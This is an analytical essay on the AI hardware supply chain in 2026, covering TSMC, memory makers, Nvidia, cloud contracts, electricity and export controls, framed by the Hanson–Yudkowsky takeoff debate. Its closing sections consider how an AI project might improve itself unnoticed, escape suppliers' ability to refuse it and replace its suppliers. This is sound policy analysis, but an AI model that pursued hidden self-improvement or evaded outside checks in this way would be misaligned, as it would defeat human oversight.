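TSMC makes the main AI processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and none of these companies could quickly move that much work elsewhere. A market analyst said of TSMC in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories." This is slightly too strong, since Huawei gets its AI chips from Chinese factories, and Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips for other companies.

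TSMC expects its revenue to grow by 44% in 2026 and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that the company used to build four or five new factories at a time but is now trying to build and equip about 20. Even so, TSMC's managers said in October that demand for AI chips still far exceeded what it could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

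New chip factories take years to build and equip. By October 2026, TSMC had finished the building for its second plant in Arizona and was installing machines, but it doesn't expect to start production there until the third quarter of 2027. It expects another plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to start production in the first half of 2028. These dates come from UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the company's call with investors. TSMC can expand faster where it already has buildings, and it expects its capacity for its newest generation of chips to more than double in 2027.

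AI can also grow for a while by taking chipmaking capacity from phones and cars. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI processors, already brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Revenue from the category grew by 22% from the second quarter to the third, while TSMC's total revenue grew by about 17%. If both kept growing at those rates, high-performance computing would account for all of TSMC's revenue in two to three years, and could then grow only as fast as TSMC. One quarter is thin evidence for a trend, but even if the category displaced all of TSMC's other business, it would grow by less than half at TSMC's current revenue.

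Packaging has more alternatives. Most customers still want TSMC's method, CoWoS, but Intel sells a competing method, and TSMC's chairman has conceded that it can be competitive on cost in some cases. Specialised packaging companies can also do some of the work. Nvidia has signed agreements worth almost $3 billion with one of these, Amkor, and plans to invest billions more at another, SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, which makes the thin boards on which the chips sit (substrates), is to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5 times.

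### Memory

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, reduces the wait by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. SK hynix has almost half the market and says customers want twice as much HBM as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

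In October 2026 SK hynix told investors that it had effectively sold all its HBM and DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, through 2029. That included orders still under discussion, and signed contracts covered only a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). SK hynix had long-term contracts with 14 major customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, and some run for up to five years.

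SK hynix (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 because the newest memory is hard to make and new plants take a long time to build. One new plant, M15X, should reach full production by the end of 2026, and the company plans to spend considerably more on expansion in 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Speicherboom* (2026).

A seller benefits when customers believe in a shortage, since they order earlier and bargain less. But customers are paying as if the shortage were real. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by more than a quarter in three months, and memory was the main reason Nvidia's purchase commitments grew. The bank Macquarie estimates memory accounts for about a third of all spending on AI data centres and expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). In the same article, an analyst at Counterpoint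 Research says most of SK hynix's extra profit came from ordinary memory, whose price had risen even faster than HBM's.

### Processors

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to late October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Hyperscalers, which run very large data centres and rent out computing, bought more than half. NVIDIA (2025) had already announced in November 2025 that its processors for cloud companies had sold out. It also described two large plans, measured in electrical power, for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for OpenAI and a first gigawatt for Anthropic.

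Developers have more choice here than anywhere else in the chip supply chain. AMD sells a rival processor, and Google and Amazon have designed their own, the TPU and Trainium, which they also rent to other developers. Broadcom helps companies turn a design into a chip that a foundry can make. It has done this for Google for years and also works with Meta. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would develop its own processors with Broadcom's help. A new design usually takes two or three years to reach a data centre.

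The main attraction of designing one's own processors is the lower price. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it spends about $1 to produce what it sells for $4. If a developer with its own design paid $2 for equivalent processors, including Broadcom's share, it would get twice as many for the same money, as long as a manufacturer could make them.

That condition is hard to meet now. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, that companies have taken over chip design to varying degrees, but TSMC is still the bottleneck for making the chips. A developer that stops buying from Nvidia must also find its own memory and packaging, and compete with Nvidia for them.

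### What do the suppliers earn?

Hanson expected a winner's suppliers to share in its gains. No AI project has won anything yet in the sense he meant, but suppliers are already taking a great deal of the money that developers and cloud companies spend. These are the results for the third quarter of 2026 (for Nvidia, the three months to 25 October):

| Supplier | Revenue | Growth over a year | Operating margin |
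|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | $78 billion | 328% | 80% |
| Nvidia | $116 billion | 103% | 67% |
| TSMC | $47 billion | 41% | 59% |
| ASML | $13 billion | 55% | 44% |

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. ASML has the lowest margin in the table even though nobody else sells EUV machines, and SK hynix has the highest even though it has two strong competitors. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to who profits. Memory is in very short supply this year, and its price can change within months. ASML sells to a handful of customers it expects to deal with for decades, and two of them provided 38% of its revenue in 2025. It has agreed higher prices with its main customers, but the increases will not take full effect until 2028.

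These profits fit the model in which a scarce input takes a growing share of costs. They also give suppliers money to expand, which makes the shortage less likely to last.

### How do the cloud contracts work?

Most developers rent computing from cloud companies instead of buying the chips themselves. A developer commits to spending money on computing over several years, and the cloud company uses that commitment to help finance data centres, which it equips with chips and runs. The developer gets far more computing than it could pay for at once, and the cloud company gets a committed customer.

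AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) adds up the contracts that companies had announced by mid-November. OpenAI had signed for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Oracle and Microsoft were each due to receive about $300 billion and Amazon $248 billion. The totals include the full value of contracts that allow spending "up to" some amount, so the developers may pay considerably less.

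**OpenAI and Microsoft.** Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and was its only large cloud supplier for years. They last revised their agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, though Microsoft remains its main cloud partner and gets new products first. OpenAI still plans to spend at least $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud through 2032, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties, opens door to Amazon and Google Cloud* (2026). It also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total.

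The revision removed a clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology advances. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have been free of the claims of Microsoft, its biggest supplier, at about the time a takeoff might begin. Now, if OpenAI's software advanced rapidly before 2032, Microsoft would have a right to use at least some of the results. The value of that right would depend heavily on whether the licence covered models that OpenAI kept for its own research.

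Oracle's $300 billion comes entirely from OpenAI, through a data-centre programme called Stargate. Oracle had to raise its own money to build for it. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle made this statement in November 2026, after raising $20 billion. Amazon is both a supplier and an investor. *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that by August Amazon had paid OpenAI all of the $50 billion it had promised to invest, $35 billion of it ahead of schedule. Amazon is also due to be the only outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's service for companies that want to run AI agents.

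**Anthropic.** More is public about Anthropic's contracts because the company has filed documents with US regulators to sell shares to the public. Its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimum amounts that it must pay whether or not it uses the computing. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of its contracts, about two thirds of the total, as impossible to cancel and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. According to a filing of 10 November, Anthropic can still leave any of the three minimum-spend agreements if the supplier seriously breaks its terms and doesn't fix the problem, and it can end parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft fails to deliver them. OpenAI has made no such filing, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are not public.

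These clauses specify when Anthropic may end the contract. For a local takeoff, it matters more whether a supplier may end it. A supplier might want to do so because its customer has become a threat, or because the computing has become worth far more than the agreed price. A long contract gives the developer some protection in either case, but the cloud company still has the machines in its own buildings, and a court might take years to rule on a dispute.

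### Data centres and electricity

Hyperscalers build most of their own data centres but rent some. AIStockWire lists Microsoft and Meta as the third and fourth largest buyers of outside computing, with contracts worth $70.9 billion and $65.2 billion. Nvidia has also committed $102 billion to cloud services and data-centre leases. There are many possible builders and landlords, and construction can be quick. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned an empty factory in Memphis into a working data centre with 100,000 processors in 122 days.

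Getting enough electricity is often slower. If the 10 gigawatts of systems that Nvidia announced for OpenAI ran at full power all year, they would use about 88 terawatt-hours. That is about a fifth of the 415 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimated all the world's data centres used in 2024. The agency expected data centres' use to more than double by 2030, but still to be only about 3% of the world's electricity. A developer needs a gigawatt in one place, soon, and at every hour of the day, which can be hard to get even though the world as a whole isn't about to run out.

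A developer short of power can build where power is plentiful, or generate its own. xAI brought gas turbines to Memphis when the local grid couldn't supply enough. Google agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and data-centre sites together. But three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers can wait years for one. Connecting a large site to the grid can take just as long. Solar panels and batteries arrive sooner, but take up a lot of land.

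In ASML's annual report, its chief executive said that the world's electricity supply wouldn't grow fast enough if the energy demand of leading AI models continued on its current path, and that the world therefore needed more efficient models and better chips. ASML benefits from that conclusion because it sells the machines for making better chips, but a developer short of power might still respond by buying them. If each new generation of processors does twice as much work per unit of electricity, a site with a fixed supply can double its computing by replacing its chips. The developer would then depend less on the power company and more on the chipmaker TSMC.

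### Money, data and people

OpenAI and Anthropic need outside money to grow at their present speed. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI is one of the largest any company has made in another, but OpenAI's computing contracts total nearly fifteen times as much. OpenAI will have to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors. Google and Meta can pay for most of their spending from advertising profits, so they depend less on investors' opinion of AI.

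Thousands of investors and lenders supply capital, but they can all lose confidence at the same time. SK hynix's finance chief acknowledged in October that large companies were looking more closely at the returns on their AI projects. The analyst who described TSMC's central position also said that chip makers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers cut back their purchases, whether because of higher borrowing costs or delays to new models. A project that depends on outside capital could therefore run short of computing power even when factories had plenty of chips to sell.

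Training data are cheaper, though no developer produces all of its own. Much of the text used to train a language model comes from public web pages, whose authors usually receive nothing. Developers pay for some of the rest. In 2024 OpenAI signed a five-year licence with News Corp, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Google also has data from YouTube, Meta from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI from X. No single publisher could stop a developer by refusing to sell, because there is so much other text.

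Specialist firms also hire people, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write and check training examples for models. This supply is easier to interrupt. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest of these firms, and some of Meta's rivals reportedly stopped using it. They could use other firms instead, so the change probably did them little harm.

A few thousand people have most of the experience in training leading models, and developers mostly hire them from one another. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each to join. High pay can move these people between companies but can't quickly produce more of them, because a new researcher needs years of training and then access to a very large number of chips. New hires also bring what they learned at their previous employers, so developers gain outside discoveries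 as well as labour.

### Which inputs are short now?

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for memory, because buyers and sellers agree about it. SK hynix says it can't meet demand, prices have risen steeply, and Nvidia has committed enormous sums to securing supplies for years ahead. The evidence for leading-edge manufacturing is almost as strong. TSMC's managers and Cotra both say capacity is short, and TSMC's construction of 20 factories at once indicates that the company believes it.

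It is harder to tell whether packaging is in short supply. TSMC's finance chief said in October that demand for its CoWoS packaging remained strong, but he promised enough capacity to meet it. Nvidia's deals with Amkor, SPIL and Kinsus could mean that packaging is short now or that Nvidia is trying to prevent a shortage later. EUV machines look like a tighter limit for 2027 and 2028 than for today. Power constraints probably vary the most, since one site may wait years for a connection while another has electricity to spare.

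This could change quickly. Customers who fear a shortage often order more than they need, then cancel some of those orders once supply improves. ASML warns in its annual report that the chip industry has always been cyclical and that the company may misjudge future demand. It sold fewer lithography machines during the AI boom, 327 in 2025 compared with 449 in 2023, although its revenue grew in 2025. TSMC's chief executive said in October that he was planning prudently for 2027, partly because expensive components were hurting sales of consumer devices.

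A shortage also hurts some developers more than others. A developer that signed a five-year contract in 2025 may hardly notice it, while one that suddenly wants ten times as much computing will find that others have already reserved most of the new supply. A project in the middle of a takeoff would have this problem unless it had foreseen its success and signed a contract early.

### How much does each developer make for itself?

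In the table, "makes it" means that a developer provides most of an input itself, "shares in it" means that it provides a substantial part, alone or with a partner, and "buys it" means that it gets nearly all of the input from others. Buying includes indirect purchases, such as the lithography a developer pays for in the price of a chip. The entries are rough, and several companies are trying to change how they get their inputs.

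| Input | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it |
| Chip manufacturing and packaging | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it |
| Memory | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it |
| Processor design | shares in it | buys it | makes it | shares in it | buys it | shares in it |
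| Data centres | shares in it | shares in it | makes it | makes it | makes it | makes it |
| Electricity | buys it | buys it | shares in it | buys it | shares in it | buys it |
| Capital | buys it | buys it | makes it | makes it | buys it | makes it |
| Training data | shares in it | shares in it | shares in it | shares in it | shares in it | shares in it |
| Trained staff | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it | buys it |

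The first three rows are the same in every column. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, differs from the others mainly in whom it can buy from, because export controls keep EUV machines and Nvidia's best processors out of China. It designs some processors and runs its own cloud, but it still seeks memory from foreign suppliers. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, South Korean media reported in October that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term contracts with Samsung and SK hynix, and that some of the Chinese companies wanted the contracts to run until 2035.

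Google provides more for itself than any of the other five. It has its own processors, data centres and profits, and is increasingly involved in producing its own electricity, so neither Nvidia nor a cloud company nor a nervous investor could stop it. But it relies on TSMC to make its TPUs and buys the memory they use. If those deliveries ended, Google would still have the world's largest private stock of AI computing, or close to it, but could not add to it. Anthropic, which competes with Google and rents TPUs from it, would face the same limit.

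## Does relying on the same suppliers keep one developer from pulling ahead?

Google and Anthropic both depend on TSMC. Hanson's economics suggests that sharing a supplier might keep one developer from pulling ahead, because suppliers take part of whatever a leader gains and sell the same improved chips to its rivals. Suppliers or their governments can also refuse to sell to the leader at all. But the shared dependence alone doesn't establish whether either company could pull ahead while deliveries continue.

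### How much of the gains do suppliers take?

Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026, allow a rough estimate of the suppliers' share of its added revenue. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Over the same period, its half-yearly spending on computing rose by $6.6 billion, and the fees it pays to partners, including the cloud companies that resell its models, rose by $2.7 billion. So about 44 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went to computing and another 18 cents to partners.

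Anthropic's spending on computing is large relative to its revenue, but the ratio fell from 200% in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. It could rise again, because by June 2026 Anthropic had signed leases worth $321 billion that had not yet begun.

Suppliers are still far more profitable than their customers. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO*. It did much worse in 2025, losing $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports. NVIDIA made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than four times Anthropic's revenue. TSMC's net profit was NT$763 billion, or about $24 billion, according to The Straits Times. TSMC kept 66.4% of its revenue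 after production costs, even though its newest and most expensive process had just lowered that margin, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

OpenAI publishes no accounts, but Microsoft owns about 27% of it and reports a share of its results. Microsoft recorded a loss of $3.1 billion on OpenAI in the third quarter of 2025 and a gain of $207 million a year later, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Given Microsoft's stake, the 2025 loss suggests that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in three months. Microsoft can also record a gain when OpenAI sells new shares at a higher price, so the later gain doesn't show that OpenAI now makes money.

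Revenue growth, unlike profit, is lower further up the supply chain. In their latest quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45%, Nvidia's by 20% and TSMC's by about 17%. At those rates Anthropic's revenue would pass Nvidia's in about two and a half years, although Anthropic has told investors that its growth will probably slow.

The suppliers' profits also don't directly help the leader's rivals catch up. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, about 43% of its net income. A customer's payment doesn't by itself make Nvidia better at AI research.

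### Do rivals get the same chips?

A developer could use its AI to help Nvidia design a faster processor, but its rivals could buy it too unless the developer had negotiated exclusive rights. New designs also reach customers quickly. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, and cloud companies had it working in about a month, according to Tom's Hardware.

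A developer may be allowed to buy chips but still be unable to get as many as it wants. Suppose two developers each buy 50 of the 100 chips a factory makes this year, and the factory will make 150 next year. If the first developer has already reserved 100 of those, the second can get at most 50, the same as before, so the first will receive at least twice as many of the same chip from the same supplier.

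In spring 2020, for example, carmakers expected a slump and cancelled chip orders, so foundries gave the capacity to companies making computers and phones. Car sales recovered within months, but the carmakers had lost their place in the queue, and in 2021 they built millions fewer vehicles than planned.

AI processors were scarce in much the same way in 2023 and 2024. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate its processors fairly and avoided sending them to data centres that weren't ready. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, later described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang to take more of their money. In emails from late 2023, Nvidia employees wrote that Musk had put X, his social media company, ahead of Tesla by redirecting 12,000 of Tesla's processors to it. Musk said Tesla had nowhere to put them.

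Nvidia has good reason to keep several large customers, since a single dominant buyer could force prices down. In 2023 it invested in CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, which became one of the first to rent out Nvidia's new H100 processors. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers have grown by 71% over the past year, while its sales to smaller clouds and other businesses have grown by 195%. The difference may reflect demand, but it is also consistent with Nvidia not wanting to depend on a few very large buyers.

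When supplies are scarce, a shared supplier can widen or narrow the gap between developers. Ordering early helps, but it is risky. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for extra Google TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, long before it can know how much it will need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if the company expected revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Even a developer that correctly predicted its own takeoff might go bankrupt before benefiting from it if it ordered a year too early.

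A developer that designs its own chips still competes with Nvidia for the same suppliers' parts and capacity. By late October 2026, Nvidia had committed to buying $69 billion worth by the end of January and another $203 billion worth over the following year.

### When is a refusal credible?

A supplier that refuses a customer loses roughly the difference between what that customer and the next buyer would pay per unit, multiplied by the number of units the customer wanted. If a developer offers $40,000 each for a million processors that other buyers would take at $38,000, the order is worth $40 billion, but refusing it costs the supplier only $2 billion. If the developer offered $80,000 each, refusing would cost $42 billion.

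So during a shortage a supplier can afford to turn away even a very large customer. But a project that is pulling ahead may be harder to refuse, because it can make better use of scarce chips than anyone else and so can offer more for them. The supplier also learns from the bid that something has changed, and if it feared the project, it might then refuse to sell at any price.

Suppliers sometimes refuse to sell to a customer for competitive reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf was a small customer, though, and could still get Claude indirectly.

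Refusing OpenAI would hurt Microsoft much more. OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of the total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an outside analysis that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past services at the end of September. Microsoft could rent the computers to others, but probably not all of them at once, and it would risk losing both the money it is owed and the value of its stake in OpenAI.

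A government can order a supplier to stop serving a customer without bearing the cost of the lost sales itself. In 2019 Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, providing about 14% of its revenue. The US then barred foundries that used American equipment from making Huawei-designed chips without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Other customers were waiting for the capacity, so TSMC's revenue still grew by about a quarter that year. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because the chip shortage had led it to sell one of its phone brands.

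Governments can also act against domestic developers. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over limits that Anthropic had placed on military use of its AI. The designation threatened Anthropic's access to customers more than its access to chips. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic, another in Washington ruled for the government in a narrower case, and both sides appealed. An American company can at least use the courts to slow its government down, which a foreign company facing export controls can rarely do.

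### Do suppliers' stakes in developers spread the gains?

Many suppliers also own part of their customers. The table shows the latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, including investments where the exact stake is not public.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 24% | $1 billion of new shares |
| Amazon | $50 billion invested | 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converted all its notes |
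| Google | none known | 13.7% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion agreed in February 2026 | $10 billion of new shares |
| TSMC | up to $500 million approved | $500 million of new shares |

Microsoft's share of OpenAI was about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and has been falling since. The percentages for Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, which used a filing made just before the company set its final share price. Broadcom, AMD and the memory maker Micron also bought shares, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. Together, Google and six other suppliers invested $26 billion at $83 a share for less than 2% of the company. Amazon had invested earlier and did much better. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the notes Amazon still holds, which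 it can exchange for a fixed number of shares, were worth about $153 billion at that price.

These stakes spread a developer's gains widely. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of gains on Anthropic in the first three months of 2026, before it had sold any of its stake in a public market. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable, Amazon's 14.7% would be worth about $1.6 trillion, more than half of Amazon's market value in mid-November.

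The suppliers' shares spread control much less than they spread money. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Owning shares also doesn't entitle a supplier to a copy of Anthropic's best model. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, in 2008 Yudkowsky added to Hanson's list the idea that competitors would end up less unequal if they could make binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects. The suppliers' shares are roughly an agreement of this kind to share money.

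Financial stakes could still bind suppliers to one project. Amazon would lose a great deal by cutting Anthropic off, and Broadcom has guaranteed much of the debt that finances chips for Anthropic to rent. But TSMC, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google competes with Anthropic using its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic, with their partners, therefore don't form two separate teams. These ties give the companies a common interest in the AI boom continuing, and a weaker interest in which developer wins.

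### Is the leader a company, an alliance or a country?

Together, these companies supply most of what each developer buys from outside. The United States and its partners in Europe and East Asia therefore control almost the whole supply chain, although no single country does. Even the Dutch company ASML uses a light source from San Diego in its EUV machines.

Those countries have used their position to exclude China. In October 2022 the US stopped American companies from selling China the best AI processors and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. US law also covers some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which let Washington control what a Taiwanese foundry sold to Huawei. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required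 licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. Japan introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

In January 2026 the US relaxed its rules on processors, agreeing to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 was behind Nvidia's best chip but much better than anything the company could previously sell there. Exporters had to show that Chinese orders wouldn't delay American ones or take foundry capacity from them, and sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the US. These conditions in effect gave American buyers priority. The US government also took some of the supplier's gains through a 25% tariff. China's government was slow to let its companies buy the chips, partly because it wanted them to use Chinese ones.

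Dependence on the same suppliers therefore makes it harder for one company to pull ahead, but easier for an alliance that controls those suppliers. If an alliance had 90% of the world's AI chips, divided equally among five companies, each company would have 18%, too little to match the other four combined. But the alliance would have nine times as many chips as everyone else combined, and could prevent others from catching up by refusing to sell them chipmaking machines. The real figures in 2025 were less extreme. The US had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers tracked by Epoch AI, and China had 15%.

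Chinese companies have got around some of the controls, however. In 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another Chinese company had ended up in Huawei's AI processors. Chinese developers have also trained models in rented data centres abroad. And the alliance doesn't control every input, since China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that are needed for chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths that would have affected some advanced chip factories, then suspended the controls for a year after talks with the US.

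An alliance may not be able to take part in a takeoff as one actor. The Netherlands and Taiwan have their own interests, and neither has any right to use what American developers build. If the US alone took the lead, its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and chips, much as a supplier might threaten a company. A single country is a more plausible actor because its government can compel companies to cooperate. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to fill certain orders before all others. In an emergency, it could therefore direct domestic chips and computing to one project, though it has no such power over a factory in Taiwan.

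### How would Hanson and Yudkowsky read this?

Hanson could point out that the most successful AI developers are still less profitable than their suppliers. When Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold, about 60 cents of each extra dollar went to suppliers and partners, some of them direct competitors. Cloud companies that sell rival models brought in 48% of its revenue. Any developer can order the next generation of processors, and several developers have stayed close to one another for years. Developers and their suppliers now also own shares in each other, much as he suggested in 2008. Export controls don't contradict his view either, because his list of things that let a winner get further ahead included legal barriers to sharing inputs.

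Yudkowsky could reply that all this evidence is about money. Amazon wouldn't learn how Anthropic's models work by receiving a dividend, and the share of revenue that Anthropic spends on computing has already fallen steeply. If Anthropic's AI made a series of rapid software improvements on chips it already had, suppliers might see nothing unusual in its orders until the improvements were complete, so they wouldn't know the project was dangerous in time to refuse to sell to it. Anthropic has warned investors that using AI in its research may make its models advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Once a project was more capable than the rest of the world, its shareholders and suppliers might be unable to enforce their contracts.

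The evidence fits Hanson's view better as long as the leader has to sell its AI to pay for more chips. Selling it sends money to suppliers, shows rivals what is possible and gives them outputs to learn from. Yudkowsky's view becomes more convincing if a developer gains more from using its best system for its own research than from selling it, and can afford not to sell. Its revenue might then grow slowly, so outsiders might not be able to tell from its sales that it was pulling ahead.

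## How quickly could a project replace its suppliers?

A project that wanted to pull ahead unnoticed would eventually need more chips, and might prefer not to buy them from outside suppliers. Past attempts by companies and governments to replace chip suppliers or build chip factories in new places give some idea of how long this takes people. An AI might do it faster, but forecasters disagree by decades about when AI could do the work without people.

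### Chips without foreign suppliers

China has tried hardest to replace its foreign chip suppliers. Its government set up a national fund for chip companies in 2014, which has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion), including further rounds in 2019 and 2024. That figure excludes a lot of local support. TSMC plans to spend about two thirds of the fund's total on plant and equipment in 2026 alone.

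SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. TSMC reached that generation in 2018. Since SMIC can't buy EUV machines, it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slow and leaves more room for error. JP Morgan estimates that an AI processor for Huawei takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for a similar chip at TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites this estimate and reports that substantially fewer of the chips on each SMIC wafer work, but gives no figure.

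SMIC is growing quickly from a small base. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*. That is about a fifteenth of TSMC's revenue. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the figures conservative.

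Huawei designs China's leading AI processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each is much weaker than Nvidia's, their total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's by the same estimate. China could make even less alone, because Huawei has relied on foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

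Memory is now Huawei's main bottleneck, but Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to shift again as Chinese memory makers expand. It estimates that between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73 times to 11 times, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, partly because SMIC fits only half as many transistors per unit area as TSMC. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about a hundredfold advantage in total computing power. Ariel Lee (2026) describes a similar pattern in one of Huawei's phone processors, whose circuits are denser than before but still much less efficient than foreign ones (*Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

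### Copying the machines

China is further behind in making the machines that chip factories use. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in early 2025, according to *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Daily Sabah. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but by December it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

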